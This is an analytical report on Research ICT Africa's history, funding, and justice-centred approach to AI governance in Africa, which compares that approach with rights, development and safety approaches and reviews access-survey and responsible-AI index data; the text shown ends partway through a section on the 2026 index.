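# Research ICT Africa and its work on AI governance in Africa

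## What Research ICT Africa is and how it came to work on AI

Research ICT Africa (RIA) is a not-for-profit think tank in Cape Town that studies how African countries govern digital technology. ICT stands for information and communication technology, which mostly meant telephones when RIA was named. RIA has since moved on to the internet, data and, from 2021, artificial intelligence (AI). It argues that African governments should treat AI as a question of justice and inequality. It has advised national governments and the African Union (AU), the organisation of 55 states, on data and AI policy.

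### What it produces and for whom

Much of the data Research ICT Africa (RIA) produces is about digital access and prices. It runs After Access, a series of nationally representative surveys of digital access and use, and keeps a database of mobile data, call and text-message prices in African countries, with quarterly figures since 2014. RIA also publishes policy papers. In November 2025 alone, according to its *Shaping what comes next* (2025), it published analyses of the new AI strategies of Kenya, Egypt, Mauritius and Zambia, and a brief on using economic policy to make AI more equitable.

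RIA also does commissioned work, and lists the World Bank, the African Development Bank, the International Telecommunication Union and several other UN bodies among its clients. It has given technical assistance to the governments of Mauritius, Namibia and South Africa, and its South African clients have included the Treasury, the competition authority and the communications regulator. It trains regulators in executive courses and teaches postgraduates at the University of Cape Town. RIA's founding director, Alison Gillwald, runs a doctoral programme in digital and data governance at the university's Nelson Mandela School of Public Governance. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) runs the yearly African School on Internet Governance with RIA and the AU Commission.

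The Commission is the AU's secretariat. It drafts frameworks and strategies, often with outside experts. The ministers responsible for the subject adopt the draft, and then the Executive Council, which consists mainly of foreign ministers, approves it. Each member state then chooses whether to apply the text, because frameworks and strategies are not binding, unlike treaties a state has ratified. RIA played a large part in drafting the AU Data Policy Framework of 2022, but such work does not necessarily change any country's law.

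### A network first, a company later

RIA's own profile cites two decades of work, while *Alison Gillwald*, a RingCentral speaker biography on an events site, describes it as a 30-year-old think tank.

The best evidence is the foreword to Research ICT Africa's *ICT Sector Performance in Africa*, dated March 2004, which describes RIA as an initiative of the Learning Information Networking and Knowledge (LINK) Centre, a training and research unit at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. The network then had members in 12 countries, and its initial members had done their first studies in 2003. RIA therefore existed as a university network by 2003, so "two decades" is about right.

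RIA registered as a company later, in 2009. South African company numbers begin with the year of registration, and RIA's is 2009/017831/08. Its entry in On Think Tanks' international directory of think tanks also gives 2009 as the founding year and lists no institutional affiliation. RIA was a section 21 company, the category for non-profit companies under South Africa's old Companies Act.

The figure of thirty years is harder to defend. LINK Centre's *Our History* dates the centre's first activities to 1996, when it was still a programme of the university's public management school. The figure is therefore roughly right if one counts from the start of RIA's parent, before it was named the LINK Centre. The RingCentral biography also gives RIA's mission as "accelerating digital inequality", presumably a slip for "equality", so it may be unreliable on exact dates.

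Gillwald worked in regulation before she moved into research. In 1995 she set up the policy department of the Independent Broadcasting Authority, South Africa's first independent broadcasting regulator. President Mandela then appointed her to the founding council of the South African Telecommunications Regulatory Authority, in 1997 according to the University of Cape Town's *Prof Alison Gillwald*. The authority had to implement the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened the country's mobile market. In 1999 she founded the LINK Centre to train regulators and policymakers in southern Africa quickly. She continued to hold public appointments while doing research. She chaired a government advisory body on digital broadcasting from 2002, joined the board of the public broadcaster in 2004 and became deputy chair of a ministerial broadband council in 2013.

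### From telephone prices to AI

The early work grew out of a complaint that African governments were regulating telephones with models from countries where nearly everyone already had one. In *The Best Policy*, an article in the magazine of Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), Waldick (2003) reported Gillwald's argument that rich countries had designed their universal-access schemes to reach the last 5% of the population, while African governments had to connect about 90%.

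The business models fitted just as badly. Operators judged customers by the calls they made and paid for, but about 70% of mobile customers in Africa were on prepaid cards, and many people mostly received calls. A Ugandan minister told Waldick that he had bought his father a phone on the condition that he only answer it. Soon a neighbour was paying the father to use the phone to call her son, and farmers in the village were calling several buyers to compare prices before sending their maize to town. An investor who looked only at outgoing calls would have missed part of the phone's value.

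The 2003 country studies found that communications could cost as much as 36% of income per head in the countries the network reviewed, against 3–5% in the global North. Several governments had given the state telephone company a temporary monopoly to pay for new lines in places without service. Gillwald's introduction to the 2004 volume reports that the number of fixed lines instead fell over that period, by 0.61% in Kenya and 10% in South Africa, while local call prices rose sharply and mobile operators overtook the fixed network. Weak regulators were part of the explanation. Uganda had one of the few effective regulators, partly by accident. The government had not arranged to fund it, so the regulator raised its own levies on the industry and could afford good staff.

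Gillwald called the reviews prototypes and warned against drawing much from such thin data, since some countries could not supply even basic telephone statistics. She also thought the usual indicators were misleading. A count of phone lines goes up when a rich household adds a second line, but it does not show when several households share one. This is the reasoning behind the household surveys. Slides by Gillwald (2017) describe a method that combines data on the supply of and demand for services, and checks both against a survey of how people in the industry see the regulator.

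Research ICT Africa (RIA) next took on internet policy, after more than 15 years of work on telecoms and with partners in over 20 African countries. Its *Africa Digital Policy* describes a project on "cyberpolicy", meaning cybersecurity, rights online and the rules for digital business. The project began as a response to a call from IDRC, which wanted regional cyberpolicy think tanks in the global South and also chose groups in India and Latin America.

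Research ICT Africa turned to AI in February 2021 with a project that ran until January 2026, described in its *Africa Just AI*. This project also grew out of a donor programme, Artificial Intelligence for Development in Africa (AI4D Africa), which IDRC and the Swedish International Development Cooperation Agency (Sida) launched in 2020. Its first principal investigator was Rachel Adams, who later left to lead the Global Center on AI Governance, a separate think tank in Cape Town. AI4D's *Just AI Center*, the funders' summary of the project, calls for African AI policy to be "informed, but not driven, by experiences elsewhere". Gillwald had made a similar point about telephones to Waldick in 2003.

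RIA's description of itself has changed along with its topics. Its On Think Tanks entry, last updated in March 2025, still uses an older description, in which RIA's purpose is to help develop a "sustainable information society" through better ICT governance. The current profile refers to a "sustainable and just digital economy" and gives RIA's vision as digital equality and data justice. Data justice means judging data by who benefits, who is harmed and who decides, as well as by privacy.

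### The change of leadership

In January 2025, RIA announced that Pria Chetty, a specialist in technology law and digital policy with over 20 years of work across the continent, would succeed Gillwald as executive director after a six-month handover. Chetty took over on 1 July. According to Research ICT Africa's *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July* (2025), Gillwald gave up all executive functions but stayed on as a Distinguished Fellow and kept her secondment to the G20 process, which South Africa chaired that year.

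The rest of the senior team is also new to its roles. Kola Ijasan, the research director, was previously an associate professor at the University of the Witwatersrand and works on housing, disaster risk and data science, fields some way from telecoms regulation. Research ICT Africa says he wants to study how AI, housing and economic inequality affect one another. Naila Govan-Vassen, formerly the operations director, became deputy director when Araba Sey stepped down. In *Naila Govan-Vassen promoted to Deputy Director*, Research ICT Africa says she had worked there for seven years and had strengthened its relationships with funders.

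### Who pays, and whether it matters

RIA's profile names IDRC, Sida, the Open Society Foundation, Mozilla and the Shuttleworth Foundation as donors but gives no amounts, though two figures are available from funders. The Gates Foundation's *Research ICT Africa* (2021) records an October 2021 commitment of $2,999,490 over 62 months, or about $580,000 a year, for research and surveys on digital inclusion and inequality. The AI4D summary puts total funding for RIA's AI work at CA$1,247,800. Connected by Data, a group that works with RIA on data governance, describes the IDRC and Sida money in its *Research ICT Africa* as a three-year grant. If the CA$1,247,800 was that grant, it came to roughly CA$416,000 a year, and later funding must have supported the project through its fifth year.

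RIA depends on grants, and there is a good deal of evidence that its donors have influenced its choice of topics. IDRC paid for the original network, and The Communication Initiative's *Connecting ICTs to Development*, a summary of IDRC's book about its programme, lists RIA among the networks whose formation IDRC "commissioned". RIA moved into cyberpolicy in response to an IDRC call, and into AI with an IDRC and Sida programme that Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) now helps to fund. FCDO wants the programme's current phase to shape "responsible and inclusive" AI policy and to scale up AI innovations. The Gates grant specifies a major focus on gender.

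The assessments of RIA's work are also tied to RIA and its funder, IDRC. RIA contracted the evaluators for New Economy Development Group's *Research ICT Africa* (2014), which studies RIA's influence on policy. IDRC paid for *How ordinary people got connected*, a ten-year evaluation that RIA published.

RIA answers concerns about donor influence by pointing to its public-interest mandate and open publication. It is a non-profit company with no shareholders, and it puts its research in the public domain. DataFirst's *Research ICT Africa* collection, on the University of Cape Town's data portal, has a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. Open data is a safeguard against donor pressure on results, because outsiders can rerun the analysis. It does much less to protect the choice of questions, because nobody can reanalyse a survey that RIA never ran for lack of funding.

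Gillwald's defence in the 2003 article was that there had to be African proposals, since governments would otherwise adopt whatever the World Bank and similar bodies had devised. This seems right as far as it goes, though the World Bank has since become one of RIA's clients. Clients can also influence research. RIA has advised the government of Mauritius and published an analysis of that country's AI strategy. The advice may have had nothing to do with AI, but a reader of the analysis would want to know about it.

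One court case offers some evidence of independence under pressure. LIRNEasia's *LINK Centre Archives* reports that Telkom, South Africa's dominant fixed-line company, accused the LINK Centre of bias while Gillwald ran it, and that the Supreme Court of Appeal rejected the claim. LIRNEasia is RIA's sister network in Asia and was clearly pleased with the ruling. The case also involved RIA's parent and an angry company, so it is weak evidence of how RIA treats its funders.

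RIA's AI work is a better guide to donors' influence. "Responsible AI" is the funders' phrase and appears in both the AI4D summary and the FCDO's goals. RIA accepted their funding but then argued that approaches based on ethics, safety and risk reduction often overlook structural inequalities in how AI is produced and its proceeds shared around the world. Donors seem to have had a large influence on RIA's decision to study AI, and rather less on its conclusions.

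## The case for governing AI by justice, and the main alternatives

RIA's criticism of "responsible AI" grew out of its researchers' observation, several years earlier, that getting more people online does not necessarily reduce inequality. When phones only carried calls and texts, a person either had one or did not, so every new subscriber narrowed the gap. Internet use varies more widely. Some people buy a little data at a time to exchange messages, while others are always connected and have the skill and money to run a business online. Gillwald (2017), in *From digital divide to digital inequality*, called the result a connectivity paradox.

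### The digital inequality paradox

RIA now calls this the digital inequality paradox: inequality grows as more people come online and as advanced technologies arrive on top of unequal access. In a village of ten, for example, three people might be online, all of them only sending messages. A few years later eight are online. Six only send messages, but two sell to customers in the city. Fewer people are offline, but the gap between the best-placed and worst-placed villagers has widened.

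Research ICT Africa extended the argument to AI in its submission to the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. People who do not bank, work or trade online leave few records, so they are missing from the data that companies use to build automated systems. Those systems then serve these people badly or discriminate against them. Meanwhile, the people who can put AI to profitable use are those who were already well connected.

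Research ICT Africa's *Lagging ICT adoption in South Africa reflects social and economic inequalities* (2018) made the partly conditional claim that, without policy intervention, the internet would mirror offline inequalities and might amplify them. By 2024 Gillwald had dropped the condition, writing in GISWatch's *From “digital divide” to “digital equality”* that data-driven technologies had made inequality worse over two decades. But in the same report she complained that hardly any good data existed on digital progress in the global South, and she answered "we don't know" when asking whether ICTs had contributed to the UN's development goals. The 2018 claim seems safer, because it is hard to hold both of her 2024 views with confidence.

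The gap can also widen while everyone becomes better off, as in the village. The paradox alone is therefore no reason to slow the spread of technology, and RIA does not treat it as one. RIA wants governments to regulate prices, quality and access to data so that more people can do more than send messages.

### Why RIA thinks fairness is too narrow

The usual remedy for biased AI is to make systems fair, transparent and accountable. Research ICT Africa (RIA) supports this but thinks it leaves out the most important questions. According to its paper *Beyond fairness*, a fairness test checks whether a system treats similar cases alike or reduces measurable bias. A test of justice also covers who develops the technology, who owns the infrastructure, who controls the data and who captures the value. It can lead to the conclusion that nobody should have built the system at all. RIA reaches that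 conclusion about systems that use biometric data to predict criminality, because better technology would not remove the injustice.

The credit scoring example in Research ICT Africa's *What does Just AI look like in practice?* shows the difference. Lenders train scoring systems on past loans, and formal lenders have long excluded rural women. An auditor might pass a system because it makes equally few mistakes about the men and women who apply. But the audit would not cover the women who never applied because no bank had ever served them.

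RIA is criticising a rather thin version of ethics here. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture body, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics that treats inclusive governance as a foundational principle, and RIA cites it with approval. Gentech News' *Research ICT Africa Develops Just AI Framework for Africa* reports a better complaint from RIA, that the dominant approaches are largely self-regulatory and come from the global North. This complaint is better because a company that regulates itself can adopt excellent principles without changing much.

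In its UN submission, RIA says that binding law from rich countries takes three things for granted: working democratic and rights frameworks, institutions capable of governing, and a level of human development that lets citizens exercise their rights. A right to complain about misuse of data is little use if the regulator has no investigators or the victim does not know the right exists. RIA also objects to the focus on personal data and privacy, because individual consent does not address harm to a whole community or the economic power a company gains by collecting data on millions of people.

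African governments have also had little say in the rules for AI. RIA cites a 2024 finding by a UN advisory body that 118 countries, many of them African, were outside the major AI governance initiatives.

The argument about missing institutions seems right, but it cuts both ways. RIA's own remedies need capable regulators, courts and well-informed citizens too.

### Data justice, from Cardiff to Cape Town

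The idea of data justice came from university researchers. The *Advancing data justice research and practice interim report* credits the "first wave" of this work to the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University and the Global Data Justice project at Tilburg University. Both wanted to move the debate from individual privacy and algorithmic fairness towards power, discrimination and exploitation.

The interim report came out of a project of the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 founding members, including the European Union, set up in 2020 to connect AI research with practice. Gillwald led the project with Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University, and Araba Sey of RIA sat on its advisory board. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London wrote its guide for policymakers with help from 12 partner organisations in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Oceania. Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022),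 in *Data Justice in Practice*, organised the guide around six pillars:

- **Power:** find out who controls the collection and use of data, and challenge that control where it does harm.
- **Equity:** deal with the root causes of injustice, and ask whether to collect data on vulnerable groups in the first place.
- **Access:** begin with the actual problems of people who do not benefit from data.
- **Identity:** remember that society and history shape the categories into which data sorts people.
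- **Participation:** involve the affected communities in deciding what the data is for.
- **Knowledge:** take local and other forms of knowledge seriously alongside technical expertise.

Leslie and colleagues presented the pillars as tools for reflection rather than as a definition, because they thought the meaning of data justice depended on context.

RIA is more specific in its UN submission. It says that data must not compound existing inequalities or undermine autonomy, that the people who generate data must share in its value, and that the opportunities data creates must be distributed equitably. It also supports four economic rights: to benefit from one's data, to access it, to be properly represented in it or stay out of it, and to help govern it. RIA adds that rights alone will not produce economic justice, and wants them written into law with mechanisms to enforce them.

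### The Just AI Framework of Inquiry

RIA applied this thinking to AI through its Africa Just AI project. RIA's *The future of AI in Africa must be just*, which introduces the papers from the project's first conference in 2024, already makes the main claim that talk of responsible AI must not crowd out questions of justice. RIA's *Grounding AI governance in justice* (2025) announced the framework's October 2025 launch, which followed three years of research.

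*Just AI Framework of Inquiry*, by Chetty and Sey, sets out nine connected lines of questioning for people who design, regulate or study AI. They include structural inequality, human rights, data justice, economic justice, democratic governance and environmental sustainability. The framework also gives weight to care and relational ethics, which judges a system partly by its effects on relationships and communities.

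Public procurement is a good test of the framework because it turns broad principles into contract terms. Dube (2026), in *Procurement as a justice failure*, argues that governments and large companies shut small African firms out of AI markets by favouring large, low-risk suppliers with long track records and requiring heavy compliance paperwork. Buyers also bundle several services into one contract, and some use opaque algorithms to choose the winner. Multinational vendors win repeatedly, and governments lose the ability to shape the systems they depend on. Dube uses the framework to recommend changes in who benefits, who carries the risk, whose knowledge counts and who has control.

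A hypothetical health ministry wants software to read chest X-rays. It advertises a single contract for software, cloud hosting and maintenance, open to firms with five years' experience of similar work.

If the ministry compared bids only on price and accuracy, it would miss most of the issues that a justice approach covers. Officials looking for structural inequality would question the experience rule, since local firms cannot build a record if they never win contracts. Economic justice concerns where the fees and skilled jobs go, and the ministry might split the contract for that reason. Under data justice, officials would settle who keeps the scans and whether the vendor may train other products on them. Human rights would cover patients' privacy and equal treatment, and sustainability would cover the electricity and water the cloud service uses. Democratic governance would require the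 ministry to publish its criteria and give patients and losing bidders a way to challenge the decision.

RIA has also used the framework to assess national strategies. In *Decoding Zambia’s National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, Nyakundi and Chetty (2025) applied four of the nine inquiries: structural inequality, human rights, sustainability and democratic governance. They approved of the planned National AI Council and its technical working groups, because clear roles make it easier to hold someone accountable. They found that the government had consulted widely but had not meaningfully included marginalised groups, and they said it should connect its environmental goals to jobs and the sharing of benefits. These are sensible points, though an experienced policy analyst might have made them without the framework. Chetty is also one of the framework's two authors, so the assessment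 is not an independent test of it.

Outside researchers have begun to use the framework. Research ICT Africa's *Africa Just AI Lab* describes a programme, begun in October 2025, to revise it with governments, companies and civil society. In March 2026 researchers and officials met in Johannesburg for the second conference. According to Research ICT Africa's *2026 Just AI Conference*, the guiding question was what governance would look like with justice "rather than capital, efficiency or innovation" as its organising principle. Research ICT Africa's *New conference proceedings* introduces the eighteen conference papers published in July.

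The more interesting papers propose institutions. Melissa Omino, Leonida Mutuku, Mark Irura and Loise Mboo examined a plan for a national collection of Kenyan language data. People currently supply such data through online piecework for very little money, and others own the resulting models. Under the plan, public money would support the collection, and language communities would hold rights in it and receive a share of the benefits. The difficulty is protecting it for decades from private capture and changes of government. Jonas Kgomo proposed a redress clause for harms that an assessment before launch would miss because they emerge only after a system is in use, such as a misdiagnosis that nobody detects for twenty years.

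Four research fellows drew lessons from the conference for southern African governments. In Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026), they call for laws that make AI decisions traceable, so that an injured person can find out what went wrong and who is liable. Their brief, *The foundations of justice-centred AI governance* (Achancho, Brown and colleagues), sets five priorities: accountability and oversight, coordination between institutions, African languages, participation, and investment in local infrastructure and skills. Most of these would fit in an ordinary AI strategy, but the demand for traceability is more specific, and a legislature could act on it.

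### Human rights, development and safety

The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG), the think tank that Rachel Adams left RIA to lead, puts human rights first. It compares the responsible-AI commitments of 138 countries, 41 of them in Africa, using benchmarks drawn from human rights. This approach is attractive because governments have already accepted the standard. A woman whom a welfare algorithm turns down can cite a right that her state recognises, whereas if she appealed to justice, she would first have to persuade someone of her theory of it. Common benchmarks also make it harder for a government to defend mass surveillance as a local priority.

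RIA agrees with much of this. At a UN panel in Geneva in July 2026, Chetty said that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights "does not scale down at borders". RIA's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reports her proposals for bringing rights into the work of ordinary regulators. Data protection authorities would set firm limits on the purposes for which companies may collect data, and give communities practical ways to withdraw consent. Competition authorities would examine AI's effects on local labour and productivity as well as who can enter the market. She also wanted rights obligations included in the technical specifications that product teams already write.

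The justice and rights approaches differ mainly over ownership. A country could protect privacy, equality and free expression and still rent every AI system it uses from abroad. RIA would call that unjust, but a rights benchmark might not count it as a failing, although a broad reading of economic rights would narrow the difference.

Supporters of putting development first have a more basic objection, which is that Africans cannot share the gains from technology they do not have. The AU's 2024 Continental AI Strategy starts from the continent's own development priorities, including inclusive digital transformation and skills. *Strategy as governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2026) finds that recent African AI policies put considerable emphasis on how AI could help with long-standing economic and social problems.

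Investment elsewhere helps explain the urgency. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which studies entrepreneurship, notes that Saudi Arabia has committed about $20 billion to data centres and cloud platforms, while most African governments leave AI to their ICT ministries rather than the president's office. On this view, adoption, training, investment and partnerships come first, and the AU's February 2026 agreement with Google follows the same approach. Angella Ndaka, the keynote speaker at RIA's own 2026 conference, warned that Kenya's draft AI Bill might overregulate small African startups while global companies escaped much of the burden.

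RIA accepts that AI will bring few benefits without electricity, connectivity and working public services. Makumbirofa (2025), in *Leveraging economic policy for equitable and just AI in Africa*, recommends incentives for inclusive AI design and taxes on digital platforms, which a development ministry could support. The disagreement is about what should come first. Makumbirofa concludes that AI strategies must first be rooted in justice if they are to transform African economies. The reasoning is that early contracts and infrastructure deals are hard to undo, so a government that waits to bargain over data and ownership may have little leverage left. This is plausible for a long cloud contract but much less so for teaching people to use AI, which few would want to delay.

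Safety is the third alternative. The University of Cape Town's *AI in Africa* (2025) calls for an African AI safety institute and mandatory safety and ethics audits of high-risk systems. It points out that election interference, disinformation and job losses do more damage where the information environment is fragile, many people work informally and social safety nets are weak. The best reason to put safety first is that some failures hurt people whoever owns the system. A diagnostic tool that misses tuberculosis is dangerous even if a local firm built it and the community shares the profits. African governments also import much of their AI, so they need people who can test it.

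A Research ICT Africa (RIA) researcher co-wrote a 2025 paper proposing an African agenda for AI safety, so the two camps overlap. But RIA's *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI* would define safety by how "fair and self-determined" a system is for the people it affects. That seems a mistake because, although fairness and self-determination matter, a regulator also needs a word for whether a system works reliably and resists misuse.

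### Whose ethics, and which aim comes first

RIA wants AI governance to reflect African philosophies such as Ubuntu, which emphasises collective well-being and relations between people. One objection is that nobody can say what an "African" ethics requires, because the continent has more than 2,000 languages and many moral traditions, and Ubuntu is a southern African term. Appeals to the community also do not settle who speaks for it or what happens to members who disagree.

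Barrett and colleagues (2025) partly answer this by deriving six major principles for responsible data science from 50 documents on African philosophy, information ethics, AI ethics and human-computer interaction. Their work shows that it is possible to be specific, but their sources are scholarly and professional texts, and agreement among them does not establish what people in Lagos or rural Malawi think. Shirley Genga, one of RIA's fellows, wants to go beyond agreement on Ubuntu principles and have the affected communities make decisions, which at least makes who speaks for them a practical question.

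RIA has a stronger reply, which is that most of its argument does not need a distinctively African ethics. People in India or Bolivia can equally ask who owns the data and who profits from it, and organisations from both countries contributed to the guide that Gillwald's project produced. The drawback is that what is African about the framework is then mostly the circumstances in which people apply it.

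The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nine broad inquiries help a regulator notice issues but do not settle what to do when two aims conflict. Suppose that in the X-ray tender the small local firm's software misses more cases of disease than the multinational's. Choosing the local firm would serve economic justice but conflict with patients' right to health. RIA's data rights can conflict too. If many people in a minority group use their right to stay out of a dataset, the system may work worse for those who remain. RIA also wants regional computing hubs, which consume the energy and water that the sustainability inquiry is meant to protect.

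RIA's best answer is a set of legal mechanisms. RIA proposes that the law treat automated decisions in welfare, policing and credit as "administrative action", the legal term for official decisions that courts can review. A judge would then ask whether the decision was lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair. This improves on a list of questions because courts have long used those tests to weigh competing interests. The approach fits welfare and policing well, but is harder to apply to a private bank's loan decision because administrative law mainly governs public power.

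RIA also supports citizen-led oversight councils that could suspend harmful systems and order their redesign, and mandatory impact assessments that draw on local knowledge. These would settle who decides, but the council would still need a way to choose between the local firm and the more accurate software. The Zambian analysis offers little guidance because its recommendations, more participation and a wider idea of sustainability, require little sacrifice from anyone. Publishing a few decisions in which officials used the framework to choose between two worthwhile aims, and explained the choice, would strengthen it more than another conference would.

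### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about what African countries lack most. If it is access, the development camp is right to begin with power supplies, connections and skills. GCG's benchmarks are most useful where governments lack suitable rules or do not follow common ones. The safety proposals assume that too few people can test systems and stop the dangerous ones.

RIA's work on the digital inequality paradox is about access in a broad sense, including the money and skill to use a connection well, while most of its Just AI work is about rules and power. But RIA's fellows say that Africa's difficulty is implementation and enforcement, and Sally Ncube, who responded to the 2026 keynote, warned about strategies whose promises are "subject to availability of funding". If they are right, a nine-part inquiry could add to the workload of regulators who already cannot enforce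 simpler laws. This is less of a problem for the administrative-action proposal, which relies on existing courts, although somebody still has to bring the case.

The value of continental frameworks is also in dispute. RIA thinks the AU's strategy takes the right general approach and wants to use the Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, as a common baseline for privacy. A shared text can save a small ministry from drafting everything itself, and governments that ask a large vendor for the same contract terms are more likely to get them. Simbarashe Knox Kaneunyenye, another of the fellows, is less patient with frameworks and wants "binding instruments" integrated with the law. On that view, an AU strategy changes little until a national parliament legislates and a finance ministry funds enforcement.

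## Measuring digital inequality and responsible AI

Two large data collections that began at RIA help show the extent to which African countries lack access, rules or enforcement. After Access is a survey of what people own and what they do online. The Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) scores countries on what their governments, universities and civil society have done about AI. RIA still runs After Access, but GIRAI now belongs to the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG).

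### Asking people what they can use

The fourth round of After Access took place in 2022 and 2023 in Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Tanzania and Uganda. According to RIA's slides in AfriSIG's *After Access 2022-2023* (2024), interviewers visited at least 1,000 households in each country and, in each household, also questioned one randomly chosen person over fifteen. Questioning whoever answered the door could have over-represented phone owners.

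A parallel survey covered at least 499 microenterprises per country, defined as non-franchise businesses with up to ten employees. Interviewers found them through the people they had already questioned and by walking a random route through the same areas. This method can reach informal traders who are not on any business register.

RIA put internet access at 38% in 2022. More than half of adults in Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda were offline. Of the respondents, 48% were held back because they lacked internet skills or did not know what the internet was. The main barrier was a lack of skills in Ethiopia, Nigeria and South Africa, and the lack of a device in Ghana, Kenya and Uganda. For people already online, the cost of data was the main limit in every country.

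In late 2024 a gigabyte of data cost $0.55 in Ethiopia, the second-lowest price in RIA's African comparison. A regulator with only that figure might overestimate Ethiopia's progress, since the survey points to people who would not know what to do with cheap data or who have no income to spend on it.

Among people who are online, 97% of both men and women use social networks. Far fewer use the internet in ways that might earn them money or save them a journey. Only 19% of men and 15% of women do online work, and 29% of men and 22% of women use government services. Microenterprises follow a similar pattern. In Ethiopia, 26% have a smartphone but only 5% use the internet for business. The figures are 28% and 13% in Nigeria, 47% and 22% in Ghana, and 65% and 38% in South Africa.

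These results fit RIA's digital inequality paradox but do not prove it, because usage figures from one round cannot show whether the differences have grown.

### How big is the gender gap?

RIA did publish gaps in basic access for three rounds, for six of the seven countries. Tanzania is missing.

| Country | Gender gap, 2012 | Gender gap, 2018 | Gender gap, 2022 | Urban–rural gap, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
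| South Africa | 36% | 16% | 2% | 23% |
| Kenya | 60% | 36% | 23% | 58% |
| Ghana | 91% | 41% | 27% | 42% |
| Ethiopia | 106% | 0% (probably missing) | 52% | 167% |
| Nigeria | 48% | 59% | 54% | 75% |
| Uganda | 116% | 29% | 57% | 110% |

RIA presumably calculates the gap by subtracting the women's rate from the men's and dividing the result by the women's rate, since some of the values exceed 100%. Neither a gap in percentage points nor one expressed as a share of men's access could be higher than 100. If 33% of Ugandan men and 21% of women were online (invented figures), the difference would be 12 points, and the gap would be 12 divided by 21, or 57%.

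The choice of formula can determine whether the gap appears to shrink or grow. Suppose that ten years earlier 13% of men and 6% of women had been online. RIA's formula would have given a gap of 117%, close to Uganda's actual figure for 2012. By that measure the gap would have halved over the decade, but in percentage points it would have grown from 7 to 12. The formula also produces larger gaps wherever few people are online, which may partly explain why Ethiopia, Nigeria and Uganda look worst.

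RIA describes the gender gaps as declining, which is true for Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. But Uganda's gap nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, and Nigeria's was higher in 2022 than in 2012. Ethiopia's gender and urban–rural gaps are both listed as 0% for 2018, probably because missing values were entered as zeros. Its urban–rural gap was 289% in 2012 and 167% in 2022. Kenya's urban–rural gap rises from -1% to 146% in six years, which is hard to believe.

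South Africa's 2% gender gap in basic access is too small to be clear evidence of a real difference. In a sample of 500 men and 500 women, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points. The result is still much better than Uganda's.

### What the survey can tell us about AI

The fieldwork began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and ended after it. Research ICT Africa lists research questions for the survey on online harms, platform work, pandemic services and how poor and marginalised people adapt digital tools, but none on AI. The survey can show who lacked the phone, skills or money needed to use a chatbot, but not who uses AI now or how many people an automated system has assessed without their knowledge.

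Research ICT Africa was still drawing on this round in January 2026, when it published a comparative report on platform work. Some of the access figures must have changed since the fieldwork, and smartphone ownership was already rising quickly in Ghana and South Africa.

GCG has collected more direct evidence on AI by adding questions to a nationally representative survey of 3,095 South Africans aged 16 and over. The main result, according to GCG's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), was that around two-thirds had a very limited understanding of the term "AI". South Africa has the smallest access gaps in the table above, so internet access alone has evidently not been enough for people to take part in debates about AI. GCG hopes to repeat the survey in other African countries.

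### From RIA to a separate centre

In November 2021 Research ICT Africa (RIA) announced that it would lead a 100-country assessment of responsible AI. In a paper the following March, Rachel Adams, who ran the project, set out a design based on human rights. The work relied on regional partners. LIRNEasia's *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), for example, describes how the organisation, RIA's sister network in Asia, oversaw researchers in 15 countries.

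The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) launched on 16 May 2024. A day later it announced a new home for the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which had also been part of RIA's work. GCG published the first edition of the index on 13 June, four weeks after its own launch, so most of the work on the index must have predated the centre.

RIA kept a small part in the first edition, which lists it as one of 16 collaborating organisations and includes Gillwald among the individuals thanked. For follow-up work in Africa, GCG turned to the Local Development Research Institute in Kenya. GCG did not mention RIA when it announced the second edition.

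The Observatory now includes much of GCG's work on Africa, such as the South African survey and a map of how people on the continent use AI. Through the Observatory, GCG also acts as secretariat to a network of policymakers from five African and two Asian countries.

### How evidence becomes a score

In *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024) divided responsible AI into 19 areas, such as gender equality, data protection and public procurement. In each area they looked for evidence under three pillars: government frameworks (laws, policies, strategies or guidelines), government actions (steps to carry out those frameworks, or other official initiatives) and non-state actors (universities, civil society and companies).

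The 19 areas and three pillars give 57 indicators. A researcher in each of 138 countries answered 98 questions per area, or 1,862 in all, about the period from November 2021 to November 2023. A central team then reviewed the answers.

To calculate a country's score, the team rated each area from 0 to 100 under each pillar and averaged the areas. It then adjusted each average with a coefficient from World Bank and Freedom House data on matters such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression. Finally, it added the three results, weighted by pillar. Adams and colleagues write only that each pillar has "a specific weight", but weights of 40%, 40% and 20% reproduce the published totals for South Africa, Rwanda, Nigeria and the Netherlands to two decimal places.

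The pillar scores below come from the Spanish edition, by Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *Índice Global sobre IA Responsable 2024*.

| Pillar | Weight (inferred) | South Africa: score | South Africa: points | Rwanda: score | Rwanda: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 40% | 3.26 | 1.30 | 29.74 | 11.90 |
| Government actions | 40% | 31.50 | 12.60 | 14.48 | 5.79 |
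| Non-state actors | 20% | 68.53 | 13.71 | 2.01 | 0.40 |
| Total | | | 27.61 | | 18.09 |

South Africa ranked 42nd in the world and first in Africa, but about half its points came from outside government, and it had almost no frameworks. Rwanda ranked 59th, and nearly all its points came from government. Its low non-state score may partly reflect the coefficient, which accounts for how freely independent groups can operate.

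### The 2026 edition, and why the scores do not compare

The current edition came out in July 2026 and covers 135 countries, 39 of them African, from November 2023 to September 2025. Africa has the lowest regional average. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* puts it at 21.79 out of 100, compared with a world average of about 35.

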